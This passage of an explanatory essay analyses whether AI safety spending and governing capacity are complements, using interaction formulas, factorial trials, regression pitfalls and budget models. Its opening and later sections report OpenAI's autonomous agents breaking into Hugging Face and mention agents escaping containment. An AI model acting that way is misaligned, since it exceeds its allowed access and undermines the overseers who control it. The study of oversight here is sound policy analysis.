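# Complementarity between spending on AI safety measures and spending on the capacity to govern them

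## What it means for the two kinds of spending to be complements

A general-purpose AI model is a system that a company trains once and then offers for many uses, from answering questions to writing software or operating a computer by itself. Such models can do harm when people misuse them or when they take actions that nobody asked for. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* recounts that news emerged in the summer of 2026 that autonomous agents belonging to OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

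Money can lower these risks by funding techniques that make the systems safer, or by funding the people, tools and legal powers needed to check what developers (the companies that train general-purpose models) are doing and make them change it. The two kinds of spending are complements if each reduces risk more when there is more of the other, and substitutes if each reduces it less. Which they are affects whether to fund one or both, and in what order.

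### Safety measures and governing capacity

Safety measures are techniques and safeguards that make an AI system less likely to cause harm. One example is a misuse filter, software that screens users' requests and blocks dangerous ones. Another is containment. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI rebuilt its research systems so that its most advanced models train without live internet access, inside virtual machines with restricted permissions. OpenAI's November 2026 policy statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, also covers alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) and the monitoring of models in use.

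Governing capacity is the staff, money, technical tools, access and legal authority that a body inside or outside a company uses to check and enforce safety. The European Union's AI Office has the legal authority to supervise models already on the market and fine their developers. Britain's AI Security Institute has technical staff who test advanced models for dangerous capabilities and try to get past their safeguards. Both descriptions come from *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jurisdictions that host no frontier developer.

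Developers have some of this capacity themselves. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. Such documentation doesn't make a model safer by itself, but it gives someone in the company grounds for stopping the run. To carry out such a decision, OpenAI has also built a central system that, according to IT之家, halts a research job's further output within 35 seconds of an order.

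Insiders know the systems and have access to them, but they answer to managers who also want the product released. Public bodies are more independent but usually see less. The four outside organisations that OpenAI admitted as "embedded assessors" in November 2026 (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) fall between insiders and public bodies in both access and independence.

Governing capacity depends on authority and technical skill as well as money, and a governing body can have plenty of one and almost none of another. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) gives the example of Basel II, an international agreement on bank capital. Regulators had the authority to make banks disclose their internal risk models but lacked the technical skill to tell whether those models did what the banks claimed. The consequences became visible in the 2008 financial crisis.

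Bodies created for AI, by contrast, tend to lack enforcement powers. Schwab and colleagues counted 31 such bodies in the twenty jurisdictions they studied and found that only four had these powers, including one that exists only in a Kenyan bill. The British institute has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit.

OpenAI's four assessors are skilled but have only partial access. ITPro reports that they can see saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as objecting that none of them can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that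 it expects to deepen the relationships.

More access would not be enough either. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that disclosure can remove secrecy but does nothing about the growing gap between what the systems can do and what their overseers can understand. It is also uncertain how much expertise a given budget will buy. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that governments struggle to recruit technical specialists, that competition for them is fiercest in AI, and that Brussels and the EU's member states are now competing for the same people.

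So a given sum spent on governing capacity has no fixed effect. Ten new testers may achieve a lot at a body that can order changes to a model and very little at one that can only publish a report. Similarly, *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, a review of research on complementary practices in organisations, urges researchers to study several elements together because a few selected elements capture an organisation poorly.

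### Spending that serves both

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) distinguishes technical safety work from technical governance work by aim. Safety research tries to improve a system directly, while technical governance work supplies analysis and tools to the people who govern it. Because one tool can serve both aims, it makes sense to classify a tool by who uses it and for what.

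| Item | Used as a safety measure | Used as governing capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation tools | A developer finds a fault and retrains the model | An inspector checks a developer's claim |
| Interpretability | A researcher locates and removes a harmful mechanism | An auditor traces a decision to its internal cause |
| Methods for verifying agreements | A device on the chip blocks a forbidden use | A government confirms that another is keeping its promise |
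| Security | A developer prevents theft of the model | A regulator relies on tamper-proof records |

Evaluation tools are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) sorted 831 proposed ways of reducing AI risk and placed testing and auditing in a class for operational processes, separate from technical safeguards and governance structures. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation that Schwab and colleagues found, 90 provide for self-assessment by developers and users of AI, and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party.

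Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025) presents it as both a way to align systems and a technical basis for audits. Goodfire's work at OpenAI serves both purposes. Its staff analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and will publish what they find. Inspectors have benefited less so far. They would like to certify that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, but *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes that problem as largely unsolved, even for models that anyone can download.

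Verification methods, which give one party more confidence that another is following agreed rules, are closer to governing capacity than to safety measures. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) treats them as the third component of an international AI agreement, after the rules and the institution that enforces them, and gives chip tracking and on-site inspection as examples. Parts of governing capacity can replace one another here. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that many ideal technical solutions do not exist yet, but that physical inspection of data centres can often replace them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that combined mechanisms may create new weaknesses instead of covering each other's.

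Researchers disagree about how to classify security. Reuel and colleagues list preventing model theft among the capacities useful for governance, while Saeri and colleagues group it with the technical safeguards. Under the definitions above, preventing theft counts as a safety measure because it constrains what can happen to the system whether or not anyone is checking.

A tool that serves both safety and governance is not evidence that the two kinds of spending are complements. If a grant for an evaluation tool helps the developer and the inspector equally, and each would have gained as much without the other, then the grant has bought two benefits for one price, but neither benefit increases the other. An analyst who counts the tool under "both" but not under "safety only" or "capacity only" will find a joint effect that is an artifact of the accounting.

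### The interaction effect

Let f stand for the safety achieved, for instance the probability of getting through a year without a serious accident. There are four situations to compare: both kinds of spending, either one alone, and neither. The interaction effect is

I = f(both) − f(safety only) − f(capacity only) + f(neither)

The two kinds of spending are complements if I is positive, substitutes if I is negative, and independent if I is zero. Medical statisticians use the same formula for factorial trials, which randomly assign patients to neither treatment, the first, the second, or both. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives the formula in terms of the share of patients who respond in each group.

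Suppose the yearly probability of a serious accident is as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | No capacity spending | Capacity spending |
|---|---|---|
| **No safety spending** | 20% | 18% |
| **Safety spending** | 16% | 10% |

Safety spending alone cuts the risk by 4 percentage points, and capacity spending alone cuts it by 2. Doing both cuts it by 10, which is 4 more than the sum of the separate effects, so the interaction is +4 points. In terms of f, which is one minus the accident probability, the interaction is 0.90 − 0.84 − 0.82 + 0.80 = 0.04. Using the accident probabilities themselves in the formula gives −4 points, because lower numbers are then better.

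The same figure can be calculated as a difference between differences, which is how *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* explains the interaction between risk factors in disease. Safety spending removes 4 percentage points of risk where there is no capacity (from 20% to 16%) and 8 where there is some (from 18% to 10%), a difference of 4. Capacity spending removes 2 points where there are no safety measures and 6 where there are, again a difference of 4. The extra 4 points therefore come from the combination and cannot be assigned to either kind of spending alone.

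Whether the two kinds of spending are complements depends on the last cell, the risk with both. If it is 14%, the effects add up exactly and I is zero. If it is 15%, the two are mild substitutes, with I at −1, although 15% is still the lowest risk in the table and someone with enough money would still pay for both. If it is 17%, adding the second programme raises the risk, because safety spending alone would have brought it down to 16%. The last two cases both count as "substitutes" but call for very different decisions. The size of I, and sometimes its sign, also depends on whether changes in risk are measured in percentage points or in proportions.

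Budgets usually move by degrees, so there is a continuous version. Let s be the amount that goes to safety measures and g the amount that goes to governing capacity. The two are complements where

∂²f/∂s∂g > 0

In words, the benefit of a little more s rises as g rises, and vice versa. Siggelkow (2002), in *Misperceiving Interactions Among Complements and Substitutes*, uses this definition for a firm's activities, with a negative value for substitutes and zero for independence. Mathematicians call a function supermodular if this cross-derivative is nowhere negative. The two versions are linked because the double integral of the cross-derivative, taken over every combination of spending from zero to the chosen levels, equals I.

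A positive I between two budgets does not mean that the cross-derivative is positive everywhere between them. The first inspectors might make safety measures far more effective, while the hundredth might mostly repeat the work of good safeguards. The two kinds of spending would then be complements at low budgets and substitutes at high ones, so a claim about complementarity needs to specify the range of spending it covers.

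A claim that the two kinds of spending are complements also needs to specify whether f, the level of safety they produce, includes the responses of developers and governments to the new spending. If it does, a joint effect can come from those responses as well as from how the techniques work. An engineer who holds behaviour fixed could then measure a positive interaction even though the interaction is negative once those responses are included.

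### Dafoe's statement of 2020

*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2020) is an early statement of the question for AI. It discusses the problem of building a safe superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, and the problem of managing the competition to build it. Developers who believe they are in a winner-take-all race have a strong incentive to cut corners.

Dafoe wrote that work on the two problems is sometimes a substitute and sometimes a complement. They are substitutes when, for example, progress in managing competition lowers the burden on safety work, or vice versa. A less intense race reduces the pressure to release a system early, so the same safety techniques provide more protection, and cheap, reliable safety techniques make a race less dangerous. They are complements when, for example, a better understanding of the risks from competition helps researchers choose which safety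 problems to work on, or technical advances in verification make it easier for countries to coordinate.

These examples are based on reasoning about mechanisms, not measurements, and "managing AI competition" is not the same as having the capacity to govern AI. A treaty that eases competition might need few inspectors. The same two activities can also be complements instead of substitutes. If competitive pressure leads developers to leave safety techniques unused, relieving that pressure makes each technique more valuable. Which effect is larger depends on whether safety techniques or the willingness to use them is scarcer.

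Dafoe then recommended a broad portfolio of work, mainly because of uncertainty about which dangers will matter most. That uncertainty would be a reason to fund both safety work and governance work even if they were substitutes.

### Who needs to know the sign

A funder who scores proposals one at a time will miss the interaction. Siggelkow describes firms doing the same with research projects, ranking them on a measure such as net present value and picking from the top. A car maker that does this will misjudge a noisy but fuel-saving transmission, which is worth more if another project quietens the exhaust and less if another has already made the engine more efficient. In the invented table above, capacity spending looks like the weaker proposal because it is worth 2 points alone and safety measures are worth 4, but it is worth 6 to a funder whose colleagues have already paid for the safety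 measures.

Siggelkow also calculated how much a manager loses by misjudging an interaction. In the model, the manager chooses the levels A and B of two activities, and the benefit is V = A + B + αAB − A² − B², where α is the interaction and the squared terms are costs. The best choice is A = B = 1/(2 − α). A manager who believes the interaction is α + δ chooses A = B = 1/(2 − α − δ) instead, which lowers V by δ² / [(2 − α)(2 − α − δ)²].

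When the two kinds of spending are complements with α = 1, an estimate that is 0.5 too low loses 11% of the attainable benefit. When they are substitutes with α = −1, the same error loses 2%. The loss is larger for complements because spending too little on A makes B look less worthwhile, so the manager cuts B as well, which makes A look even less worthwhile. With substitutes, spending too little on A makes B look more worthwhile, so the manager spends more on B, which partly makes up for the shortfall in A.

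This result comes from one convenient function in the theory of firms, and the gap between complements and substitutes is not always so wide. A manager who ignores the interaction by setting α to zero loses 25% of the attainable benefit both for complements (α = 1) and for substitutes (α = −1), though the absolute loss is three times as large for complements. Still, the result gives a funder some reason to investigate a suspected complementarity before a suspected substitution.

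Whether the two kinds of spending are complements matters to legislatures choosing policy instruments. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a regulator who wants more investment in safety. In the model, audits and fines increase investment without extra public funds but reduce the profits from adopting AI, while subsidies increase both investment and profits but require public money. A legislature that plans to use both would want to know whether a subsidy makes an audit more or less useful. The order of steps matters too. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) observes that mandates and budgets determine whether a government can carry out its commitments. If the two kinds of spending are strong complements, a law requiring safeguards will fall short when nobody is able to check them, as will a well-staffed inspectorate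 when there are no good safeguards to require.

A company has to divide its people between building safeguards and reviewing their use, and decide how much outside scrutiny to accept. A developer who says strong safeguards make inspection unnecessary is assuming that safeguards and inspection are substitutes, while a critic who says safeguards mean little until outsiders can check them is assuming they are complements. Both assumptions can be plausible, and the definitions don't favor either.

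The disagreement is therefore empirical, and settling it would require observing or estimating four quantities. *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors* explains that epidemiologists look for additive interactions when deciding where to direct treatments, because these interactions show where an intervention will do the most good. As of December 2026, no published study appears to directly estimate the joint effect of safety spending and capacity spending on AI risk. Even a positive estimate would not be enough to set a budget, which also depends on costs and diminishing returns.

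## How a joint effect is measured

### Factorial trials

A factorial trial is the surest way to observe all four quantities in the interaction formula. A researcher with 400 organisations would randomly assign 100 to each of the four situations. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything but the spending, including traits that nobody recorded. The average outcome in each group estimates one term of the formula.

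Fisher and Yates introduced factorial trials for farming in the 1930s, according to *On Randomization-based and Regression-based Inferences for 2^K Factorial Designs* (2016). Economists now run them too. In *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments*, Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich (2025) counted 27 in five leading journals between 2007 and 2017. Their online appendix describes one that Olken ran in Indonesian villages. He randomly chose some villages to face a higher chance of an external audit and, in a separate draw, chose some where he would increase participation in accountability meetings. Both treatments were forms of governing capacity, so the trial couldn't show how capacity combines with anything like a safety measure. A trial in Tanzanian schools came closer because it varied both resources and accountability.

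A trial that leaves out one of the four groups to save money cannot measure the interaction. For example, a trial might compare safety spending alone with both kinds of spending together, which have accident risks of 16% and 10% in the previous section's invented figures. The 6-point gap is the effect of governing capacity where safety measures already exist. The interaction also depends on the effect of capacity without those measures, which this comparison doesn't show.

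Adding an untreated group, with a risk of 20%, still doesn't show whether safeguards and capacity are complements, because no group received capacity alone. If capacity alone would have brought the risk to 18%, the two are complements, with an interaction of 4 points. If it would have brought the risk to 14%, the interaction is zero, and at 12% the two are substitutes. The trial's data would be the same in all three cases. So an evaluation that finds that safeguards plus inspection work better than safeguards alone shows that inspection is useful there, but not that the two are complements.

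An analyst can set limits on the missing figure by making an assumption about it. Here, assuming that safety measures and the capacity to govern them are not substitutes implies that capacity alone leaves a risk of at least 14%. Twinam (2016), in *Complementarity and Identification*, works out what such assumptions can establish more generally. These limits help someone who already has grounds for believing in complementarity, but they aren't evidence for it.

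### The product term

With data from all four groups, analysts usually fit a regression, an equation that relates the outcome to the treatments:

y = β₀ + β₁A + β₂B + β₃AB + ε

Here y is the outcome, A is 1 for an organisation with safety spending and 0 for one without, B is the same for capacity spending, and ε is everything else that affects the outcome. The product AB is 1 only where both are present. The predicted outcome is therefore β₀ with neither, β₀ + β₁ with safety spending alone, β₀ + β₂ with capacity spending alone, and β₀ + β₁ + β₂ + β₃ with both. When these are put into the interaction formula, everything except β₃ cancels, so β₃, the coefficient on AB, is the interaction effect. If y is the chance of an accident-free year, the invented table gives β₁ = 4, β₂ = 2 and β₃ = 4 percentage points.

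The other coefficients are easy to misread. β₁ is the effect of safety spending when capacity spending is zero, not its average effect. A reader's comment on a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman describes a study of hospitals in which the coefficient on leadership was about +1 and the coefficient on its product with hospital size (0 for small, 1 for large) was about −1. According to the comment, the researchers concluded that leadership mattered everywhere, but more in small hospitals. With these coefficients, the effect is actually about 1 in small hospitals and about zero in large ones.

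Coding each treatment as −½ and +½ instead of 0 and 1 avoids this problem when the groups are equal in size. The coefficient on A is then the average of A's effects with and without B, which is 6 points in the invented table, and the coefficient on the product is still 4.

If A and B are amounts of money instead of yes-or-no treatments, β₃ is the cross-derivative, and the equation makes it the same at every level of spending. If the two are complements at low budgets and substitutes at high ones, fitting the equation will give a single estimate between the positive and negative values, possibly near zero. Detecting the change of sign requires extra terms or separate estimates for different spending ranges.

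The joint effect can also depend on a third factor, such as the governing body's legal authority. Suppose C is 1 where the body has authority and 0 where it doesn't, and B now counts only its staff. The regression then needs the product ABC as well as the pairwise products. The interaction between safety measures and staff is β_AB without authority and β_AB + β_ABC with it. The first could be zero and the second large, since inspectors who can't order a change may add little to a safeguard. A study that leaves out authority will estimate a mixture of the two, which may not match either.

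### When nobody assigns the spending

Companies and governments choose their own spending, so researchers mostly have to work from those choices. In the adoption approach, they check whether organisations with one practice also tend to have the other, after allowing for recorded traits such as size. If two practices are complements, sensible managers should tend to adopt both or neither. *Complementarity in Organizations* (Brynjolfsson and Milgrom, 2012) describes looking for such clustering as perhaps the most common test of complementarity.

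The performance approach sorts organisations by whether they have both practices, one or neither, and fits the regression with the product term to a measure of their performance. It tests the interaction more directly because it doesn't assume that managers know which practices benefit their organisations. Regressions across countries usually work the same way.

Neither approach is safe from traits that the researcher can't see. Suppose there are 1,000 companies, half well managed and half badly managed. Good management adds 10 points to a company's safety score, and the two practices do nothing at all. Well-managed companies adopt each practice with a probability of 90%, badly managed ones with a probability of 50%, and every company decides on the two practices independently. The expected numbers are:

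| | Both | A only | B only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Well-managed companies** | 405 | 45 | 45 | 5 |
| **Badly managed companies** | 125 | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| **Average score from management** | 7.64 | 2.65 | 2.65 | 0.38 |

To a researcher who can't observe management, both the adoption and performance approaches will suggest that A and B are complements, even though both results come entirely from management. In the adoption approach, 530 companies have both practices, compared with the 490 expected if adoption of A and B were unrelated. In the performance approach, 7.64 − 2.65 − 2.65 + 0.38 is about 2.7.

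If the practices are rarer, so that well-managed companies adopt each with a probability of 50% and badly managed ones 10%, the practices still cluster (130 companies have both, compared with the 90 expected if adoption were independent), but the performance regression now gives an interaction of about −2.7. The same hidden trait can therefore make the practices look like complements or substitutes, depending on how common they are.

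*An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design* (Athey and Stern, 1998) uses a general model to analyse how tests for complementarity between practices can err when firms differ in costs and returns that researchers don't observe. The direction of the error depends on whether the practices really are complements and on how the unobserved returns to one practice correlate with those to the other. Under some conditions, several different tests err in a similar direction, so agreement between tests is only weak evidence that their result is correct.

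One remedy is to find something that shifts the adoption of a practice but is unrelated to the hidden returns. Hong, Kueng and Yang, in *Estimating Management Practice Complementarity Between Decentralization and Performance Pay*, used regional differences in how steeply Canadian income tax rises. Steeper taxes leave employees with less of a bonus, which gives firms a reason to avoid performance pay. That reason should have little to do with how well the firms are run. The method is valid only if this is true, and the data alone can't confirm it.

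A study of banana farming shows how much the choice of method can matter. Blazy, Fares and Thomas (2025), in *Are less polluting and synergistic farming technologies complementary?*, surveyed 607 farms in Guadeloupe and Martinique about two ways of controlling root-attacking worms. Farmers can leave the land fallow for a year, or plant disease-free seedlings raised in a laboratory. Few farmers do both, although the combination cuts pesticide spraying against the worms by half, because the fallow year cleans the soil and the clean seedlings keep the worms from returning quickly.

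With farm income as the outcome, the performance approach suggested that the two methods were complements. So did the adoption approach, which found a correlation of 0.64 between the unexplained parts of the two decisions. The researchers then fitted a model that estimates the correlation between farmers' hidden traits separately from the joint effect. The correlation fell to 0.18 and the joint effect was −0.58, which indicates that the methods were substitutes.

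The negative estimate is significant only at the 10% level and depends on a particular statistical model of how farmers choose, so Blazy and colleagues' description of it as robust seems too strong. But their explanation is plausible. Specialised growers lose a lot of income from a fallow year and prefer the seedlings, while cautious smallholders prefer the fallow, so few farmers see a private gain in paying for both.

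The case also shows that whether two methods are complements or substitutes depends on whose benefit f measures. The two methods can be complements in reducing pesticide use but substitutes in the farmer's own returns. The same could happen in AI, where developers choose safeguards and outside scrutiny partly for their effect on sales and reputation. Data on what developers adopt together would then show the joint benefit to developers, which may differ from the joint effect on risk to the public.

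Ennen and Richter reviewed studies of complementarity in management and economics and found mixed evidence for individual organisational practices. The results may differ partly because firms do, and probably also because of the methods used.

### How much data an interaction takes

Even a perfect factorial trial measures an interaction less precisely than it measures the average effect of one treatment. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2023) derives this. Suppose N units are divided equally among the four groups, and the outcome has a standard deviation of σ within each group. The average of n units has a variance of σ²/n, and variances add when one independent average is subtracted from another.

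The main effect of A, meaning its average effect over units with and without B, compares one half of the sample with the other. Its standard error, the typical size of the estimate's random error, is

√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

The interaction combines four averages, each from only a quarter of the sample, so its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

In his original 2018 post, Gelman checked the standard-error formulas by simulation. With 1,000 units and σ = 10, the standard error was 0.63 for a main effect and twice as large, 1.26, for the interaction.

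With the same sample, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of the main effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so halving one takes 4 times the data. An interaction as large as the main effect therefore needs 4 times the sample to reach the same precision relative to its size. If the interaction is half as large, its standard error must be halved again, which takes 16 times the sample. In general, the multiple is 4 × (main effect ÷ interaction)².

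Gelman treats half the main effect as a reasonable default for the size of an interaction, assuming treatments that work about equally well for everyone. Some readers objected that there is no general reason to expect this, and Gelman agreed that the figure depends on the application. If safeguards add nothing without enforcement and 40 points with it, the main effect is 20 points and the interaction is 40, so the interaction needs no more data than the main effect. In the invented table, the main effect of safety spending is 6 and the interaction is 4, so the interaction needs nine times as much data.

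Researchers often design a trial to have 80% power for the main effect, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. That requires a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors. An interaction half that size, with twice the standard error, is only 0.7 standard errors from zero, and the chance of detecting it falls to 10%. Any significant estimate of that interaction is also misleading, because only an estimate inflated by luck can reach significance. In Gelman's simulation, the significant estimates average 2.4 standard errors, more than three times the true effect.

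In some published studies, researchers conclude that a treatment's effect differs between two groups because it is significant in one and not in the other. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, lists this error among the reasons so many small studies of interactions seem to succeed. Suppose safeguards cut incidents by 10 where there are inspectors and by 5 where there are none, with a standard error of 4 each time. Only the cut of 10 is significant, but the difference of 5 between the two effects has a standard error of 5.7, so it is quite compatible with zero.

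If the product term is dropped, the coefficient on A in a balanced trial estimates the main effect, β₁ + β₃/2, with a standard error √2 times smaller than that of β₁ in the full equation. When the interaction is zero, the main effect equals β₁, so the shorter equation estimates the effect of A alone more precisely. Otherwise, the coefficient estimates the average of A's effects with and without B. In the invented table, the shorter equation gives 6 points for safety spending, but a government that funded only safety measures would get 4.

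Muralidharan and colleagues found that 19 of their 27 factorial experiments had used the shorter equation, which leaves out the interactions. When they put the interactions back, more than half of the results lost statistical significance. The full equation is less precise, so some real effects will fail to reach significance, and the losses don't show that half of the published effects were wrong. But readers had taken the results as showing what each treatment does by itself, and for many of the results there was too little data to tell.

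Dropping the interaction term when a test finds no significant interaction does not solve the problem, because a test with 10% power will miss a real interaction nine times out of ten. Gelman advises continuing to estimate interactions and accepting large uncertainty about them. A best guess with a wide range is more useful to a funder than "not significant", which is easy to misread as "no interaction".

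### Percentage points and ratios

The sign of an interaction can depend on the scale, as it does if the yearly risk of a serious accident is 20% with neither safety measures nor governing capacity, 10% with either alone, and 4% with both.

The risk is 20% with neither kind of spending, 10% with either one alone, and 4% with both. Measured in percentage points, the two are substitutes, because together they reduce the risk by 16 points, 4 less than the sum of their separate reductions. They are complements when the effect is measured as a ratio. Each alone halves the risk, so two independent effects would leave a risk of 5%, which is higher than the 4% with both. Safety measures multiply the risk by 0.5 without governing capacity and by 0.4 with it.

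Both calculations are correct. With these starting figures, they disagree in the same way for any joint risk above zero and below 5%. Complementarity in percentage points is impossible with these figures because it would require a joint risk below zero. The more each measure achieves alone, the less room there is for a joint effect on this scale.

Software often sets the scale without the user noticing. An ordinary regression on risks measures effects in percentage points. Logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no outcomes, measures them as ratios of odds. The odds of an accident are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. On that scale the example again shows complements, with the joint odds about 16% lower than independent effects would give. Two teams could therefore apply standard methods to the same figures and report joint effects with opposite signs.

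Percentage points are usually the right scale for a funding decision because they translate directly into accidents avoided. Across 1,000 company-years, the four situations above would produce 200, 100, 100 and 40 accidents. A funder who has already paid for safety measures can prevent 60 more accidents by adding capacity, compared with 100 if there were no safety measures. Although the two are complements in ratios, that funder is still weighing the price of capacity against 60 accidents prevented.

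Ratios are better for applying an estimate to a place with a different starting risk, provided that the proportional effects are stable. If the untreated risk there is 2% instead of 20%, the four figures would be 2%, 1%, 1% and 0.4%. Ratios also suit questions about mechanism, such as whether two barriers fail independently. If each barrier stops half of all dangerous events and they fail independently, using both should reduce a 20% risk to 5%. The 4% figure is lower, so the barriers work better together than independence predicts.

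If accidents differ a lot in severity, neither scale is enough. A funder would then want f to measure expected harm, with each accident weighted by its damage.

### From an interaction to a budget

Suppose a funder has 100 to divide between safety measures, s, and governing capacity, g, and the safety achieved is f = √s + √g. The cross-derivative is zero, so the two do not interact. The best choice is still to spend 50 on each, because each kind of spending has diminishing returns. An even split gives f = 14.1, while spending all 100 on one gives f = 10.

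An even split can also be best when the two kinds of spending are mild substitutes. Subtracting 0.05√(sg) from the function above makes the cross-derivative negative everywhere, but dividing the budget evenly gives 11.6, while spending it all on one gives 10.

Now let f = 3s + g + 0.01sg. The cross-derivative is 0.01, so the two are complements at every level of spending. But with a budget of 100, one more unit of s adds 3 + 0.01g, which is at least 3, while one more unit of g adds 1 + 0.01s, which is at most 2. All the money should therefore go to s, which gives f = 300, compared with 225 for an even split.

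In this example, the complementarity affects the split only when the total budget, M, exceeds 200. The best amount for safety measures is then 100 + M/2, and the rest should go to capacity. A funder with 300 would spend 250 on safety measures and 50 on capacity.

If the best division of the money funds both, the last unit adds the same amount to f whichever one it is spent on. Finding that division requires knowing how high each return starts and how fast it falls, as well as the interaction. So it doesn't follow that both should be funded if they are complements, or only one if they are substitutes.

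### Why AI is a hard case

Few companies train the most advanced models, which limits every method described so far. For the table's invented accident risks, a factorial trial with 80% power to detect the interaction would need about 10,400 company-years of observation, or more than 500 years with 20 developers. If all the risks were a tenth as large, the trial would need about 123,000 company-years. Counting each model as a separate observation adds less information than the number of models suggests, because models from one developer share methods, staff and management.

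The developers also affect each other. If one publishes a safety technique, its competitors can use it, and a public testing body may deal with all of them. The "safety only" and "neither" groups would then get some of what the other groups got, and the estimated joint effect would shrink towards zero or change in ways that are hard to predict.

Spending decisions respond to events as well. OpenAI rebuilt its containment and admitted outside assessors in the months after its agents broke into Hugging Face. An adoption test would count these as two practices adopted together, though one incident may explain both. If governments hire inspectors mainly after accidents, a simple comparison of outcomes could even make inspectors appear harmful.

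Because disasters are rare, researchers turn to proxies such as reported incidents or a model's failure rate on a test. Recorded incidents are a treacherous proxy here, since governing capacity affects how many of them anyone notices. Suppose safety measures cut true incidents from 100 to 50, capacity prevents none, and capacity raises the share of incidents that come to light from 30% to 60%. The records would then look like this:

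| | No capacity spending | Capacity spending |
|---|---|---|
| **No safety spending** | 30 | 60 |
| **Safety spending** | 15 | 30 |

Safety measures seem to prevent 15 incidents where there is no governance capacity and 30 where there is some. An analyst who assumed that every incident was recorded would report a complementarity of 15 incidents, although capacity prevented none. Ratios give the right answer in this example because safety measures halve the number of recorded incidents with or without capacity. They would be wrong if inspectors were better at finding some kinds of incident than others and safety measures changed the mix of incidents.

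Test results avoid the problem of reporting, but a joint effect on the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses may be weak evidence about the risk of a theft or of an agent escaping its containment.

Spending labels also introduce errors. Suppose a budget lists 100 under "safety" and 100 under "governance", but both sums pay for the same kind of model testing, and the benefit is the square root of the total. Either sum alone gives a benefit of 10, and both together give 14.1, so the regression result looks like substitution between two kinds of spending when there is only one, with diminishing returns.

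Random errors in the labels weaken an interaction more than either main effect because, as another comment under Gelman's post notes, a product of two unreliable measures is less reliable than each of them. If 80% of the variation in each recorded budget is real, and the budgets and their errors are unrelated, only 64% of the variation in their product is real. A true coefficient of 4 on the product would be estimated at about 2.6, and detecting it would take at least 50% more data.

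## Models of how safety measures and governing capacity combine to reduce risk

Whether safety measures and governing capacity are complements or substitutes depends on what the capacity does. It may lead developers to use safeguards they would otherwise leave out, catch incidents that the safeguards miss, or achieve nothing until the safeguards reach some minimum standard. Simple models of these mechanisms are easiest to follow if they assume that developers do not change the amount of safety work they do when a government hires inspectors.

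### Getting developers to use safeguards

A misuse filter does nothing in a product that ships without it. Suppose a safety measure removes a share s of the risk wherever developers really apply it, and governing capacity g determines the share of cases, a(g), in which they do. If R₀ is the risk without any measures, the remaining risk is

R = R₀(1 − s·a(g))

The safety achieved is f = 1 − R, so a little more s adds R₀·a(g) to it, and

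∂²f/∂s∂g = R₀·a′(g)

This is positive whenever more capacity leads to more use. For larger steps, the interaction is R₀ times the increase in s times the increase in a.

Let R₀ be 20%. Research raises s from 0.2 to 0.5, and new inspectors raise a from 0.4 to 0.8:

| | Few inspectors (a = 0.4) | Many inspectors (a = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak safeguards (s = 0.2)** | 18.4% | 16.8% |
| **Strong safeguards (s = 0.5)** | 16% | 12% |

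Better safeguards alone cut the risk by 2.4 percentage points, and more inspectors alone cut it by 1.6. Together they cut it by 6.4 points, which is 2.4 more than the sum of their separate effects. The two are also complements in proportional terms, since better safeguards lower the risk by 13% when there are few inspectors and by 29% when there are many.

The size of the effect depends on how many developers would use the safeguard anyway. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) uses the term "safety tax" for what developers give up to make a system safe, including any performance. The tax is low for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. This training also makes models more useful, so developers already apply it routinely. Because *a* is close to 1 even without inspections, the interaction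 is close to zero.

Scientist AI, a proposed kind of system that would explain and predict but pursue no goals of its own, is at the other extreme. Dung and Mai expect it to perform much worse than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, and doubt that private developers would accept the lower performance. Enforcement therefore adds the most value to research on safeguards that developers have a commercial reason to avoid.

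However, inspectors can't always raise *a*, because an order to use a technique won't achieve much if the technique isn't ready. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier developer using scalable oversight protocols in production. These protocols are methods for supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors, and so far they have shown progress only in limited scenarios.

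The share a also has to be weighted by risk. Suppose the inspectors get 80% of developers to comply, but the remaining 20% account for half of the risk. Then a is 0.5 instead of 0.8, and the interaction in the example falls from 2.4 points to 0.6.

### Catching what safeguards miss

Some governing bodies can stop incidents themselves, for instance by blocking the release of a model whose faults got past the developer's safeguards. Suppose safety measures stop a share p of incidents, capacity stops a share q, and the two fail independently. The remaining risk is

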